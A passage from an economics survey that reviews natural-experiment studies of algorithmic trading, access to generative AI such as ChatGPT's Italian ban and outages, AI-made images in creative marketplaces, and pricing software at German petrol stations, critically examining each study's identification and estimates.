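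The instrumental-variable estimate assumes that autoquote changed trading costs only by encouraging algorithms. But people also saw fresher prices and might have traded more keenly as a result. Hendershott and colleagues respond that messages in the most active stocks rose by about 50 percent as autoquote spread, which they find hard to attribute to people. However, other things were also changing during those months, and the comparison between stocks implies a much smaller change. If people accounted for half of the 0.50 basis points, the effect of algorithms would be 0.26 basis points for every $100 per message instead of 0.52. The 0.50 would still be the effect of autoquote, whether people or algorithms responded to it.

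Measured trading costs fell after autoquote, but they would have risen if autoquote had only corrected the displayed prices. Suppose the displayed offers are $20.00 to buy and $20.10 to sell, and a new seller offers $20.06 that the clerk has not yet typed in. A buyer who pays $20.06 appears to pay 1 cent above the old midpoint of $20.05. With autoquote, the midpoint is $20.03 and the same purchase appears to cost 3 cents. Sales to the $20.00 offer would appear cheaper, but a better selling offer should attract mostly buyers, so measured costs would rise overall.

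The comparison between stocks also leaves out any benefit they all shared. Hendershott and colleagues think algorithms probably improved prices in related markets, such as options and index futures. If prices in stocks without autoquote improved for the same reason, the constant for each day would absorb that gain, and the market-level effect would be larger than the estimate.

### Rain between Chicago and New York

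Futures on share indexes, which are contracts to buy or sell the index later, trade near Chicago. Exchange-traded funds that hold the same shares trade in data centres near New York. Prices usually move in Chicago first, so a firm that sees the Chicago price early can predict which way the New York price will move. According to 2017 slides by Shkilko and Sokolov, a signal between the two areas took 6.5 milliseconds through the fastest cable and 4.5 by microwave, which travels between towers in an almost straight line.

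In 2011 and 2012, only a small group of firms had microwave links, because the US government limited the number of licences. Heavy rain or snow blocks microwaves, and the firms' systems then switch automatically to cable. Each storm therefore temporarily removed the fastest firms' lead, so researchers could study the effect on the market without knowing what the firms' algorithms did.

Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, compared trading during storms with trading in dry weather. They confirmed that New York prices reacted to Chicago two milliseconds later when it rained or snowed, which is the extra time a signal takes by cable instead of microwave. During these disruptions, price impact fell by up to 6.7 percent and trading costs by up to 5.2 percent.

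In the 2016 draft, Shkilko and Sokolov added up the rain and snow recorded every 15 minutes at 83 weather stations along the route, because one narrow band of rain anywhere can break the link. They defined heavy precipitation as a total more than one standard deviation above average. About a tenth of all intervals met this definition, and an episode lasted 49 minutes on average. The regression relates trading in 100 funds to precipitation and to an index of expected market volatility. The average cost of buying and then selling a share in these funds was 1.9 cents, so a 5.2 percent saving is about a tenth of a cent per share, or 10 cents on 100 shares.

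This design measures the effect on all traders, because a storm affects every fund at once and the study compares storms with other times. Many of the non-adopters, the traders without microwave links, are market makers. When rain slowed the fastest firms, these market makers lost less on outdated offers and could charge everyone less. Trading costs fell by more than the lower losses would explain, since market makers' revenue also fell. Shkilko and Sokolov suggest that cautious market makers returned with better offers, or that the fast firms switched to making offers themselves. Their data don't identify the traders, so they can't say which.

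The savings are an average over all periods of heavy precipitation. Some storms probably left the links working, so a complete outage may have had a larger effect.

### Checking the rain

Rain could also affect trading through investors' behavior, since other research finds that bad weather makes them gloomier and slower to react to news. Shkilko and Sokolov therefore looked at periods when it rained heavily in Ohio, which all the microwave routes cross, but hardly at all at either end of the routes, and found similar results. Rain over Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, far from the routes, had no effect on New York trading.

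Firms mostly used their limited microwave capacity to send prices from Chicago to New York, so losing the link when it rained should have mattered little to trading in Chicago. Rain did not change price impact or trading costs there.

The most convincing check uses a change in the winter of 2012–2013, when a microwave company began selling the latest prices to anyone who paid a modest subscription. Over the next two years, rain no longer had any detectable effect on trading costs. If the earlier effect had come from rain changing traders' moods, it should have continued.

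After the subscriptions began, price impact, trading costs and volatility fell, as they had during storms. These effects lasted longer than a storm's, but the comparison is weaker. The change affected every fund at once, so Shkilko and Sokolov could only compare September to November 2012 with February to April 2013, controlling for expected volatility. Their estimate would therefore include the effect of anything else that reduced trading costs that winter.

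The number of trades fell during storms, probably because the fast firms had fewer outdated offers to accept, but it rose in the 100 funds after the subscriptions began. In the long run, lower costs seem to have attracted new trading, which a storm lasting less than an hour could not do.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

Ordinary traders paid less after autoquote was introduced, and they also paid less when rain disrupted the microwave links on the Chicago route. These results are compatible because autoquote gave fresh prices to every firm with an algorithm, including market makers, which could then withdraw outdated offers, whereas microwave links gave only a few firms a two-millisecond lead. Other traders' offers were therefore briefly outdated whenever prices moved in Chicago.

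In the earlier example, autoquote reduces the share of buyers who trade against a market maker's outdated offer, perhaps from a half to a quarter. Microwave links raise that share again, and rain temporarily lowers it. In both studies, price impact and trading costs moved together, as this explanation predicts.

The rain study measures the effect of a few traders having a speed advantage. It doesn't show what would happen without algorithms, because algorithms kept trading over the cable during storms. The autoquote study measures the effect of more algorithmic trading in general, starting from a market where people still handled most trades.

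The studies also cover different periods and assets (individual companies' shares in 2003, funds in 2011 and 2012), so part of the contrast may have other causes. The evidence from 2013 helps because it comes from the same funds and route as the 2011 and 2012 evidence. Trading costs fell when everyone could buy the fast prices, as they had in 2003 when the exchange gave everyone fresher quotes.

### Servers beside the exchange

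Co-location lets trading firms put their computers next to the exchange's, which shortens the distance orders travel. It combines the two changes just described, because it attracts more algorithmic trading and gives the firms that pay for it an advantage over those that don't.

In *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2021) use the introduction of co-location in many countries as an instrument for algorithmic trading in 42 stock markets between 2001 and 2011. They measure algorithmic activity from messages, as in the autoquote study. Their data cover more than 21,000 companies in an average year.

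More algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made prices adjust to information more efficiently, but it also made prices more volatile over short periods. Prices may be more volatile because they adjust to news faster, so Boehmer and colleagues held constant how efficiently each stock's price adjusted and whether the company was in the news, and volatility still rose. On days when algorithms increased volatility, they also made trading more expensive. Small companies' stocks benefited less, and their volatility increased more.

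The study also examines large institutions such as pension funds, whose orders may take hours or days to complete. A narrow spread helps them little if fast traders notice a large buy order and push the price up before it is filled. Boehmer and colleagues used records of institutions' trades to estimate the execution shortfall, meaning how far the price moves against a large order while it is being filled. The shortfall was smaller when algorithmic trading was heavier, so institutions gained on average, though some may still have lost.

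Co-location is a less convincing instrument than autoquote or rain. Boehmer and colleagues assume that it has little direct effect on a market, but an exchange that builds space for fast traders' computers may well upgrade the rest of its trading system at about the same time, which would benefit everyone. The dates are also a problem because several fall during the global financial crisis, which made trading more expensive and prices more volatile, and affected some countries more than others. The start dates they list include April 2008 for France and Belgium, and November 2008 for Australia, Canada and Japan.

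Some of the dates may be wrong. Boehmer and colleagues took them from exchanges' announcements and news reports, while earlier researchers mainly asked exchange officials. Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, in *Algorithmic trading and market quality*, point out that the dates from these two sources differ. Errors in the dates would usually make the estimated effect too small.

### Company filings go online

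The EDGAR system, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's electronic archive of company reports, is the closest parallel in finance to digitised property records. Before EDGAR, investors who wanted a company's full annual report had to get a paper copy or pay a data service. The Commission moved companies onto EDGAR in ten groups between 1993 and 1996, generally moving larger companies first. Researchers can therefore compare companies in the same way that Raymond compares counties.

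Gao and Huang (2020), in *Informing the Market*, find that after a company joined EDGAR, individual investors' trades became better predictors of its future share price. Professional analysts also produced more information about the company, and its share price reflected information more efficiently. Small investors previously had the worst access to company reports, so in this case the new technology helped people who might otherwise have lost to better-equipped traders.

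*The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies* (Goldstein, Yang and Zuo, 2020) uses the same rollout to study the companies themselves. Companies on EDGAR raised more money by selling shares and invested more, but their investment responded less to their own share price. This is probably because investors who can read a company's report for free have less reason to do their own research, so the share price contains less that managers don't already know. Shimao's simulated investors relied less on their private clues for a similar reason.

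Neither study measures algorithmic activity, and in the mid-1990s most readers of these reports were people. The results therefore reflect easier access to data, whoever used it. They matter for the property records because they show that people can respond strongly when records go online. Raymond's human house investors did not respond this way, perhaps because they could visit a house themselves, while few shareholders could inspect a company.

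## Gains and losses of access to generative AI

House investors and trading firms build their own models and keep them private, but companies that use generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) mostly rely on a few models made by others, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A regulator can therefore block or restore access across a whole country, a software fault can cut it off for an hour, and a website can allow or ban AI use on its platform. Researchers know when these changes happened, so they can compare outcomes before and after, even if they can't see who was using the model.

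### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT for violating privacy law, and the service returned in late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares software developers in Italy with developers in Austria, France and Spain, where ChatGPT still worked. The data come from GitHub, where programmers store and share code and every change is recorded. They cover about 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began.

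A user counts as active on a given day if GitHub recorded any output, such as new code. About 23 percent of users were active on an average day. The difference-in-differences estimate is that the ban raised this share by 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the ban had no detectable overall effect.

Less experienced developers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became 1.9 percentage points more likely to be active, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced developers closed fewer issues (the bugs and requests listed for a project). Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise. The ChatGPT of spring 2023 was much worse at programming than today's models, so a ban now might well have the opposite effect on beginners.

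The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reached a very different result. It used hourly data on about 8,000 professional developers and found that Italian output fell by around 50 percent for two business days, then recovered. The later paper replaces it. The two measures differ, since a developer who does half the usual work still counts as active that day, but a result that changes this much with the sample and the measure is weak evidence about output.

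Many people also got around the ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after it, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, kept working. If half of ChatGPT's Italian users evaded the ban without trouble, the measured effect would be about half the effect of losing access. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound.

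The estimate averages over all the Italian users in the sample, including those who had never used ChatGPT, but it is not a market-level effect, because it includes no prices and because programmers in the four countries often work on the same projects. If an Italian left a bug alone and a Spaniard fixed it, the project would lose nothing, but the comparison would count one fewer fix in Italy and one more in Spain.

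### Share prices during the ban

Share prices respond to what investors expect a ban to do, so they can reveal an effect that four days of output can't. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9 percent during the ban. According to Mirova's summary of the study, which has the same title, the researchers also used matched companies elsewhere in Europe for comparison.

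Profits lost during the ban can't explain the 9 percent gap. If a company's shares are worth 20 years of its profits, a month with no profit reduces their value by 1/240, or about 0.4 percent. Investors must have feared a much longer ban or wider restrictions, unless exposed companies' shares fell for some other reason that month. The 9 percent gap is therefore a poor measure of what companies lost from four weeks without ChatGPT.

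It is also the difference between two groups, and the ban could affect both. If investors expected customers to move from exposed companies to less exposed ones, the less exposed companies' shares would rise and the gap would overstate the exposed companies' loss. If the ban lowered all Italian shares by 3 percent, the gap would not include that loss.

The ban also affected financial analysts, who supply information to the stock market. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts covering the same company, so that news about the company could not explain the difference. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI, according to software that detects AI-written text, and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. This is good evidence that the Italian analysts had come to rely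 on the tool, but it does not show whether investors had less information overall, because foreign analysts could have filled the gap.

### Hours without ChatGPT

Users also lose access to ChatGPT through accidental outages. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studies eight major outages that fell within US stock market hours between February and August 2023 and lasted between 18 minutes and four hours.

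Trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports a fall of roughly 10 percent of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports roughly 6 percent. Both articles describe research done at Singapore Management University. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with more institutional owners who trade often.

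*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses 21 outages from 2023 and 2024 to study trading by small investors in 2,340 stocks. Trading is usually busiest near the opening and closing of the market, so simply comparing the hours before and during an outage would mislead. The paper compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. If ChatGPT failed from 11:00 to 12:30 on a Thursday, the paper would compare a stock's trading between 11:00 and 11:05 that day with its trading at the same time on each of those earlier days.

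Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during ChatGPT outages. The effective spread, which is what ordinary traders pay, fell by 4.4 percent, and price impact fell by 15 percent. As in the rain study, the spread and price impact cover all trades in a stock, not only those of small investors. Traders who had never used ChatGPT therefore also paid slightly less during outages, which is a second-order effect.

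Trading volume is a weaker measure of harm or benefit, because an investor who waits for the outage to end may make the same trade an hour later.

Researchers disagree about why price impact fell. Cheng and colleagues also found lower price impact, which they attribute to fewer well-informed traders. They find that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. Another researcher argues that ChatGPT gives many small investors similar answers, so they make the same mistakes together. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall after small investors sold and then recover within days, as one would expect from an overreaction. Common movements across stocks accounted for 17.0 percent of the variation in their returns at normal times and 11.4 percent during outages.

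Both accounts may be partly right, since one study finds its strongest effects among institutions and the other is about how small investors trade. But some of He's estimates seem too large for the proposed cause. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5 percent during outages, although small investors traded only 5.6 percent less. Market-wide volatility is the same for every stock, so 2,340 stocks add little information about it, and with only 21 outages, a few unusually calm hours could affect the estimate.

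### Short interruptions and lasting adoption

An outage shows what happens when people suddenly lose a tool they are used to. For example, an investment firm might stop employing people to read company reports because ChatGPT summarises them. It can't rehire them for a two-hour outage, so it trades with less information than it had before it adopted ChatGPT, and the outage overstates what adoption added. An outage can also understate the long-run effect, because the new firms and products that adoption brings don't disappear during a short outage. The rain study found that short-run and long-run effects differed, with fewer trades during storms but more after the fast firms permanently lost their advantage.

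The effect may also change as more people adopt AI. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI first makes prices more accurate, because traders understand more, and later makes them less accurate, because users' errors coincide. The paper also finds that prices adjusted to information more slowly during ChatGPT outages. If the model is right, a 2023 outage shows the difference between a market with few AI users and one with none, and the result can't be extended to a market where nearly everyone uses AI. Cheng similarly notes in Lee's article that the study's results come from a period when relatively few people traded with ChatGPT's help.

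Outages have become a weaker test of losing access to generative AI because users can now switch to another model. In a survey of 237 people, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that respondents typically used two or three AI assistants. Two thirds used ChatGPT, 48 percent used Google's Gemini and 25 percent used Anthropic's Claude.

Suppose generative AI raises trading volume by 10 percent over what it would be with no AI at all. If nobody can switch when ChatGPT fails, volume falls by nearly the full amount. If 60 percent of the AI-assisted trading moves to another model within minutes, the measured effect is only about 4 percent of the no-AI volume. If everyone can switch, the measured effect is zero, even though investors depend on AI just as much. A smaller estimate in a later year could therefore mean that AI matters less, or only that more people have a backup model. That estimate would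 also mostly reflect people without a backup, who are probably not the large institutions. He accepts that switching probably makes the estimates too low.

Outages are still frequent. ChatGPT had its third disruption of 2026 by mid-May (The Asia Business Daily, *How Many Times This Year?*). Researchers can study outages at several providers together. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that covers outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This gives more events, but when one provider fails, the other two are still available unless they fail at the same time.

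### An image marketplace admits AI-made work

A lasting change in access avoids some of these problems. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large website that sells stock images. In December 2022 the website announced that it would accept images made with AI, and the rule took effect about six months later. Sellers had to label these images, and the website suspended sellers who lied. Researchers can therefore see which images came from AI, which they usually can't in other markets.

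The website barred AI-generated pictures of real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam treat each search keyword as a market and compare changes in about 1,450 affected keywords, such as "tennis ball", with changes in a comparison group of 395 branded keywords, such as "Tesla". Their model includes a constant for each keyword and each month.

The table gives the effects on the markets open to AI. The 2025 column converts the paper's log coefficients into percentages and covers the period starting seven months after the announcement. The 2026 column comes from a newer abstract by Goldberg in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

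| Outcome | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists, all | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists making images without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales, all | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The total number of sales grew, and sales of human work fell by about 30 percent in both versions. The estimates for total sales and the number of artists changed a lot between versions, so their sizes are uncertain even though their direction is clear.

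This study is market-level in the sense used here because it counts all the sellers and separates work made with AI from work made without it. It can't measure an effect on prices, because the website charges the same for every image. Artists get about a third of what the buyer pays for each use, perhaps a dollar, so those who make images without AI lose income through fewer sales. Where sellers set their own prices, some of the loss would probably come from lower prices.

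The 22 percent fall in the number of artists making images without AI is harder to interpret than the figure for sales, because it includes some artists who switched entirely to AI as well as those who left.

Some of the fall came before the website accepted any AI images, so competition from AI images on the website can't have caused it. In the six months after the announcement, the number of new images in the affected markets fell by 11 percent. Goldberg and Lam think artists left because of the coming change. But outside tools were also improving at the time, and a customer can generate a picture of a tennis ball more easily than a usable picture of a real brand's product. If customers switched to those tools, the estimates include the tools' effect as well as that of the website's rule. Goldberg and Lam consider this unlikely, because customers pay the website mainly for images with reliable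 sources and clear rights.

The branded markets may also not be a clean comparison. Their trends were similar to those of the other markets before the change, but buyers took 82 percent of new branded images in an average month and only 24 percent of the others. The comparison also assumes that artists did not move between markets. If artists who stopped photographing tennis balls began photographing cars, the branded markets gained images and the estimated loss elsewhere is too big. Goldberg and Lam therefore gave more weight to branded markets whose pictures looked least like those in the affected market, and the estimated fall in new images made without AI shrank from 20 to 13 percent. This is consistent with some spillover, but it doesn't rule out more, since a photographer can move to a very different subject.

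### Illustrators who did not use AI

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, follow individual artists on Pixiv, a Japanese website for drawings in the style of anime and manga, so they can separate artists who adopted AI from those who didn't. On 3 October 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was very good at this style. The next month, AI made about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics, because it could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. Kim and colleagues therefore compare illustrators with comic artists.

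Only about 0.5 percent of the 674,668 illustrators who had posted before the launch went on to post mainly AI work. Most AI images came from newcomers, who posted about 15 works a month, compared with fewer than two for established illustrators. The estimates for established illustrators are therefore almost entirely about non-adopters.

Established illustrators posted 10.1 percent fewer works than if they had followed the comic artists' trend. The most productive 1 percent posted about 15 percent fewer, while the less productive half posted about 7 percent more. Illustrators who linked to shops or paid subscriptions cut back more than others.

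Viewers also paid less attention to human illustrations. The number of times they bookmarked each one, saving it to their collections, fell by 28 to 32 percent relative to comics. Some of this drop is dilution. If viewers had saved the same total number of new illustrations and treated AI and human work alike, AI's 22 percent share would have reduced bookmarks per human illustration by 22 percent. The rest could be because viewers preferred the AI work, or because some of them turned to comics, which would raise bookmarks in the comparison group and make the loss look larger than it was.

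Kim and colleagues also compared drawings based on different franchises, such as Pokémon. Human illustrations lost more bookmarks in the franchises where AI images were most numerous relative to earlier posting, which supports the explanation that AI images competed with human ones. The same pattern in the number of posts is statistically weaker (p = 0.075).

The study directly estimates a second-order effect on posting and attention. It doesn't estimate the effect on income, because viewing is free and the data don't include artists' earnings from subscriptions and commissions. It also ends in March 2023, six months after the launch, when artists had had little time to retrain or leave the profession.

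### More exposed and less exposed occupations

Several studies lack a group that AI leaves unaffected, so they compare people or products that AI affects more with those it affects less. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses the leak of an image model to compare anime-style images with other images on a Chinese website for commissioned art. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024, ranked by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. It finds little sign that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations through 2023.

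Such a comparison can only show how much more one group changed than the other. As with the two groups of buyers in Alder, it misses any loss that both groups share, for instance if illustrators take up photography and push photographers' earnings down too. An estimate near zero for artists is therefore consistent with AI having had no effect or having lowered every artist's earnings by the same amount.

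How much of AI's effect a comparison misses depends on how much AI affects the comparison group. The image website banned AI from its branded markets, so AI could affect them only indirectly. On Pixiv, AI generated a few of the comics, and comic artists competed with illustrators for the same viewers. ChatGPT could affect every artistic occupation in the United States, and artists can move between occupations, which is also one reason estimates like these don't add up to a national effect.

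## Adoption inferred from prices: petrol stations and online shops

Researchers could date the ban on ChatGPT from a regulator's announcement and identify AI-made images from sellers' labels. Petrol stations don't announce when software starts setting their prices, and the companies that sell the software keep their customer lists private. But under a scheme that began in 2013, German stations must report every price change to a government office within a minute, and websites and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers.

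*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these reports to infer which stations had adopted pricing software, then estimated how the software affected margins. A station's margin is the pump price without tax minus the wholesale price, and it averaged 8.3 cents per litre. The study found that margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

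### Finding the week when a station changed

The data cover 16,027 petrol stations from January 2016 to December 2018. According to the trade press, pricing software became widely available in Germany in mid-2017. The companies that sell it promise that it reacts quickly and continually to the market, so a station's pricing should change abruptly when it adopts the software.

In the working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for that change in three markers: the number of price changes a station makes in a day, the average size of a change, and how many minutes the station takes to change its price after its nearest rival does. The last marker exists only for stations with a rival of another brand within a kilometre.

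For each station and marker, the researchers tested whether the marker differed before and after a given week, allowing for the price of crude oil. They ran this test for each of the roughly 110 weeks left after excluding the first and last 15 percent of the period. The week with the highest F-statistic, where the change stands out most clearly from the station's usual ups and downs, is the best candidate for a break. They counted a station as an adopter if the best candidates for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. For example, a station that began changing its prices more often in mid-June 2017 and responding to its rival faster in early July would count as an adopter, but not if the faster responses had started in November.

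Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the version that the journal accepted. That version drops the size of price changes as a marker and adds two others: how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil price shocks and how strongly they respond to local weather. A station still needs breaks in two markers within four weeks, and about 20 percent of stations qualify.

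Requiring two breaks matters because a break in one marker is almost no evidence that a station adopted software. In the 2021 version, 12,919 of the 13,022 stations tested had a statistically significant break in the number of price changes. The changes were also modest. The average station went from about six price changes a day to nine, and the average response time fell from just over an hour to 54 minutes, which is slow for software that reacts continually.

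Two breaks can also fall close together by chance. If a station's two break weeks were independent and equally likely to be any of the 110 weeks, they would land within four weeks of each other about 8 percent of the time. With three markers, at least one pair would do so about 23 percent of the time. By this rough calculation, chance could produce well over a thousand of the 3,323 stations that the 2021 version classes as adopters. However, chance would not put more than half of the adopters' break dates in the spring or summer of 2017, so something did change at many stations when the software was supposed to have arrived.

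It is harder to establish whether the software was responsible. The trade magazine that dates its arrival to that summer was describing a product from a2i Systems, a Danish company that told the researchers it had never been active in Germany. Another supplier, Kalibrate, did have contracts with German petrol brands. Raymond could check her list of algorithmic investors against company websites and staff profiles, but there is no similar evidence for individual petrol stations. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software that stations use.

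### The headquarters instrument

Stations that adopted pricing algorithms were in denser areas and faced more competitors than other stations, and they may also have had better managers. In an ordinary regression, the estimated effect of adoption on margins is almost zero. Assad and colleagues believe these differences bias the estimate towards zero, so they use an instrumental variable.

The instrument is the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted the software by a given month. A station's owner decides whether to install it, but the brand's headquarters can make it cheaper by offering training, technical help or a subsidy. Mobil did this when it introduced contactless payment in the United States in 1997. Station owners had to buy new pumps for up to $17,000 each, and the company gave them $1,000 back per pump. In the German data, a station was 6.5 percentage points more likely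 to have adopted the software if the share of adopters in the rest of its brand was 10 points higher.

The instrument works only if headquarters does not decide whether to adopt in response to conditions around a particular station. That is plausible for a brand with hundreds of stations. After accounting for brand size, the researchers also found no relationship between a brand's adoption and the population around its stations or the number of competitors.

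The brand's decision must also affect a station's margin only by leading the station to adopt, which is a harder assumption to defend. A headquarters that promotes pricing software might also tell its stations to aim for higher margins, or start setting prices centrally. Either change could raise margins without any algorithm and could also produce breaks in the markers.

Assad and colleagues replaced the brand's share with that of a different brand in the same market and found no effect. The original estimates are therefore unlikely to reflect a local boom, but they could still reflect a change of strategy within the station's own brand. They also used a different instrument, the availability and reliability of fast internet near the station, because most pricing software runs on remote servers. Fast internet is a shared input, like online property records, and no petrol brand controls it.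 This instrument gave somewhat larger estimates than the headquarters instrument. Areas that get fast internet early may differ in other ways, but a change in one brand's strategy would not explain these estimates.

### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Suppose 200 of 1,000 petrol stations use the software, which raises their margin from 8 cents to 9, so its true effect is 1 cent. The break test finds 150 of them, misses 50, and wrongly labels 100 of the other 800 stations as adopters.

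Only 150 of the 250 labelled adopters use the software, so their average margin is 8 + 150/250 = 8.60 cents. The 750 labelled non-adopters include 50 adopters that the test missed, so their average is 8 + 50/750 = 8.07 cents. The difference is 0.53 cents, about half the true effect of 1 cent. Most of the underestimate comes from the 100 false adopters, which lower the average for labelled adopters from 9 to 8.60 cents.

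Assad and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because errors in the labels usually shrink the estimated effect. But with an instrument, the same errors can exaggerate it. Suppose the 1,000 stations are split equally between two brands, and only one brand's headquarters supports the software. At that brand, 180 of the 500 stations use it, compared with 20 of 500 at the other. The brands' average margins are 8.36 and 8.04 cents. Dividing the 0.32-cent difference by the 32-percentage-point difference in adoption gives the correct effect of 1 cent.

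But the researchers see only the test's labels. With the same error rates as before, the test labels 135 real adopters and 40 non-adopters as adopters in the first brand, and 15 real adopters and 60 non-adopters in the second. The labeled adoption rates are therefore 35 percent and 15 percent, a difference of 20 percentage points. The instrumental-variable estimate is then 0.32 / 0.20 = 1.6 cents, which is too high.

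If errors are equally common in every brand, the published effects on adopters' margins may be too large. But the errors alone could not produce an effect, because if the software did nothing, the two brands would have the same margins and the estimate would be zero.

A station without software can also be mistaken for an adopter when it responds to a rival that has it. If the rival starts changing its price nine times a day, the station may change its own price more often too. This seems uncommon, because in 390 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets only one station ever counted as an adopter. In about 30 markets both stations appeared to adopt in the same month, and leaving these out did not change the results.

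### Markets where none, one or both adopted

Comparing a station that adopted a pricing algorithm with the one across the road has the same weakness as comparing the two groups of buyers in Alder, because the rival may raise its price when the adopter does.

Assad and colleagues therefore also compare whole markets, which they define as postcodes. For each postcode with two stations, they average the stations' margins, so the average includes any change at a station that did not adopt. They compare postcodes where neither, one or both stations adopted. The difference between postcodes where both adopted and those where neither did is the all-against-none effect described in the first section.

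The table gives the 2021 estimates of the change in margins, in cents per litre. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Change in margin | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All adopting stations | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Adopters with no rival in the postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopters with a rival in the postcode | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two-station markets, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
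| Two-station markets, both adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

An algorithm can raise a station's margin by softening competition, or by tracking demand and wholesale prices better than a person does. Better tracking should help a station with no rivals just as much. The estimated effect on those stations' margins is indistinguishable from zero, which Assad and colleagues interpret as evidence that competition is the channel. But the confidence interval also includes the 0.9-cent effect estimated for stations with rivals, so this comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

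The two-station markets provide better evidence. Margins rose by 38 percent where both stations adopted and did not rise where only one did, and the confidence intervals for the two estimates barely overlap. The 38 percent estimate is still imprecise because only about 100 of these markets had two adopters.

The size of the effect also varies between versions of the study. The 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors reported that adopters' margins rose 9 percent, but only where they had competitors, and 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted. In 2021 the second figure became 38 percent. Clark and Ershov give about 15 percent for adopters and almost 40 percent for markets of two or three stations where all adopted. The announcement of a talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30 percent for the same markets. The abstract of the published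 article contains no percentages, but it confirms the pattern, which has not changed between versions. If the instrument is sound, full adoption probably raises margins by between a quarter and two fifths.

An unchanged average margin could hide a gain for the adopter and an equal loss for its rival. Assad and colleagues tested this by looking only at the non-adopters in two-station markets, and found that their margins did not change significantly after the rival adopted. Where both stations adopted, drivers paid about 4 cents more per litre, or 2 euros more for a 50-litre tank. The increase per litre is the 3.2 cents of extra margin plus 19 percent sales tax, rounded.

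These comparisons assume that software in one postcode does not affect prices in the next. The average station is 1.4 kilometres from its nearest competitor, so some drivers must be crossing postcode boundaries to fill up. Redrawing the markets as circles with a one-kilometre radius did not change the main findings. If higher prices spread to neighbouring postcodes, the comparisons would understate the effect.

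### How two algorithms can keep prices high

A station that cuts its price wins customers only until its rival matches the cut. The cut may pay for itself if the rival takes an hour to respond, but if the rival follows within minutes, both stations sell about as much petrol as before at a lower margin, so neither has much reason to cut. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices above the competitive level in this way without an agreement.

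The German data contain signs of this. Where both stations had adopted, a station was 18 percentage points more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about 10% of days. The estimated fall in undercutting with two adopters is 13 percentage points. This is larger than the 10% baseline allows, so the estimate must be imprecise, though it is in the expected direction.

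Margins also rose slowly. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations adopted, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is significant at the 5 percent level. Assad and colleagues take the delay as evidence that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable, since algorithms in simulations also take a long time to learn this. If the software had simply ignored rivals, margins should have jumped at once.

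The last figure, though, comes only from markets where both stations had adopted by the end of 2017, because the data stop a year later. If the software had a larger effect in those early markets from the start, the estimates would rise over time even without any learning. The regressions also include a constant for each market and one for each month, so they have the weakness shown in the Cedar and Dogwood example.

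### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

Algorithms can raise prices even if they don't learn. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied frequent price records from large online retailers. Some changed prices about once a week and others several times an hour, and some responded automatically to a rival's price change. In their model, published in 2023, simple rules of this kind can raise prices even though every firm is competing.

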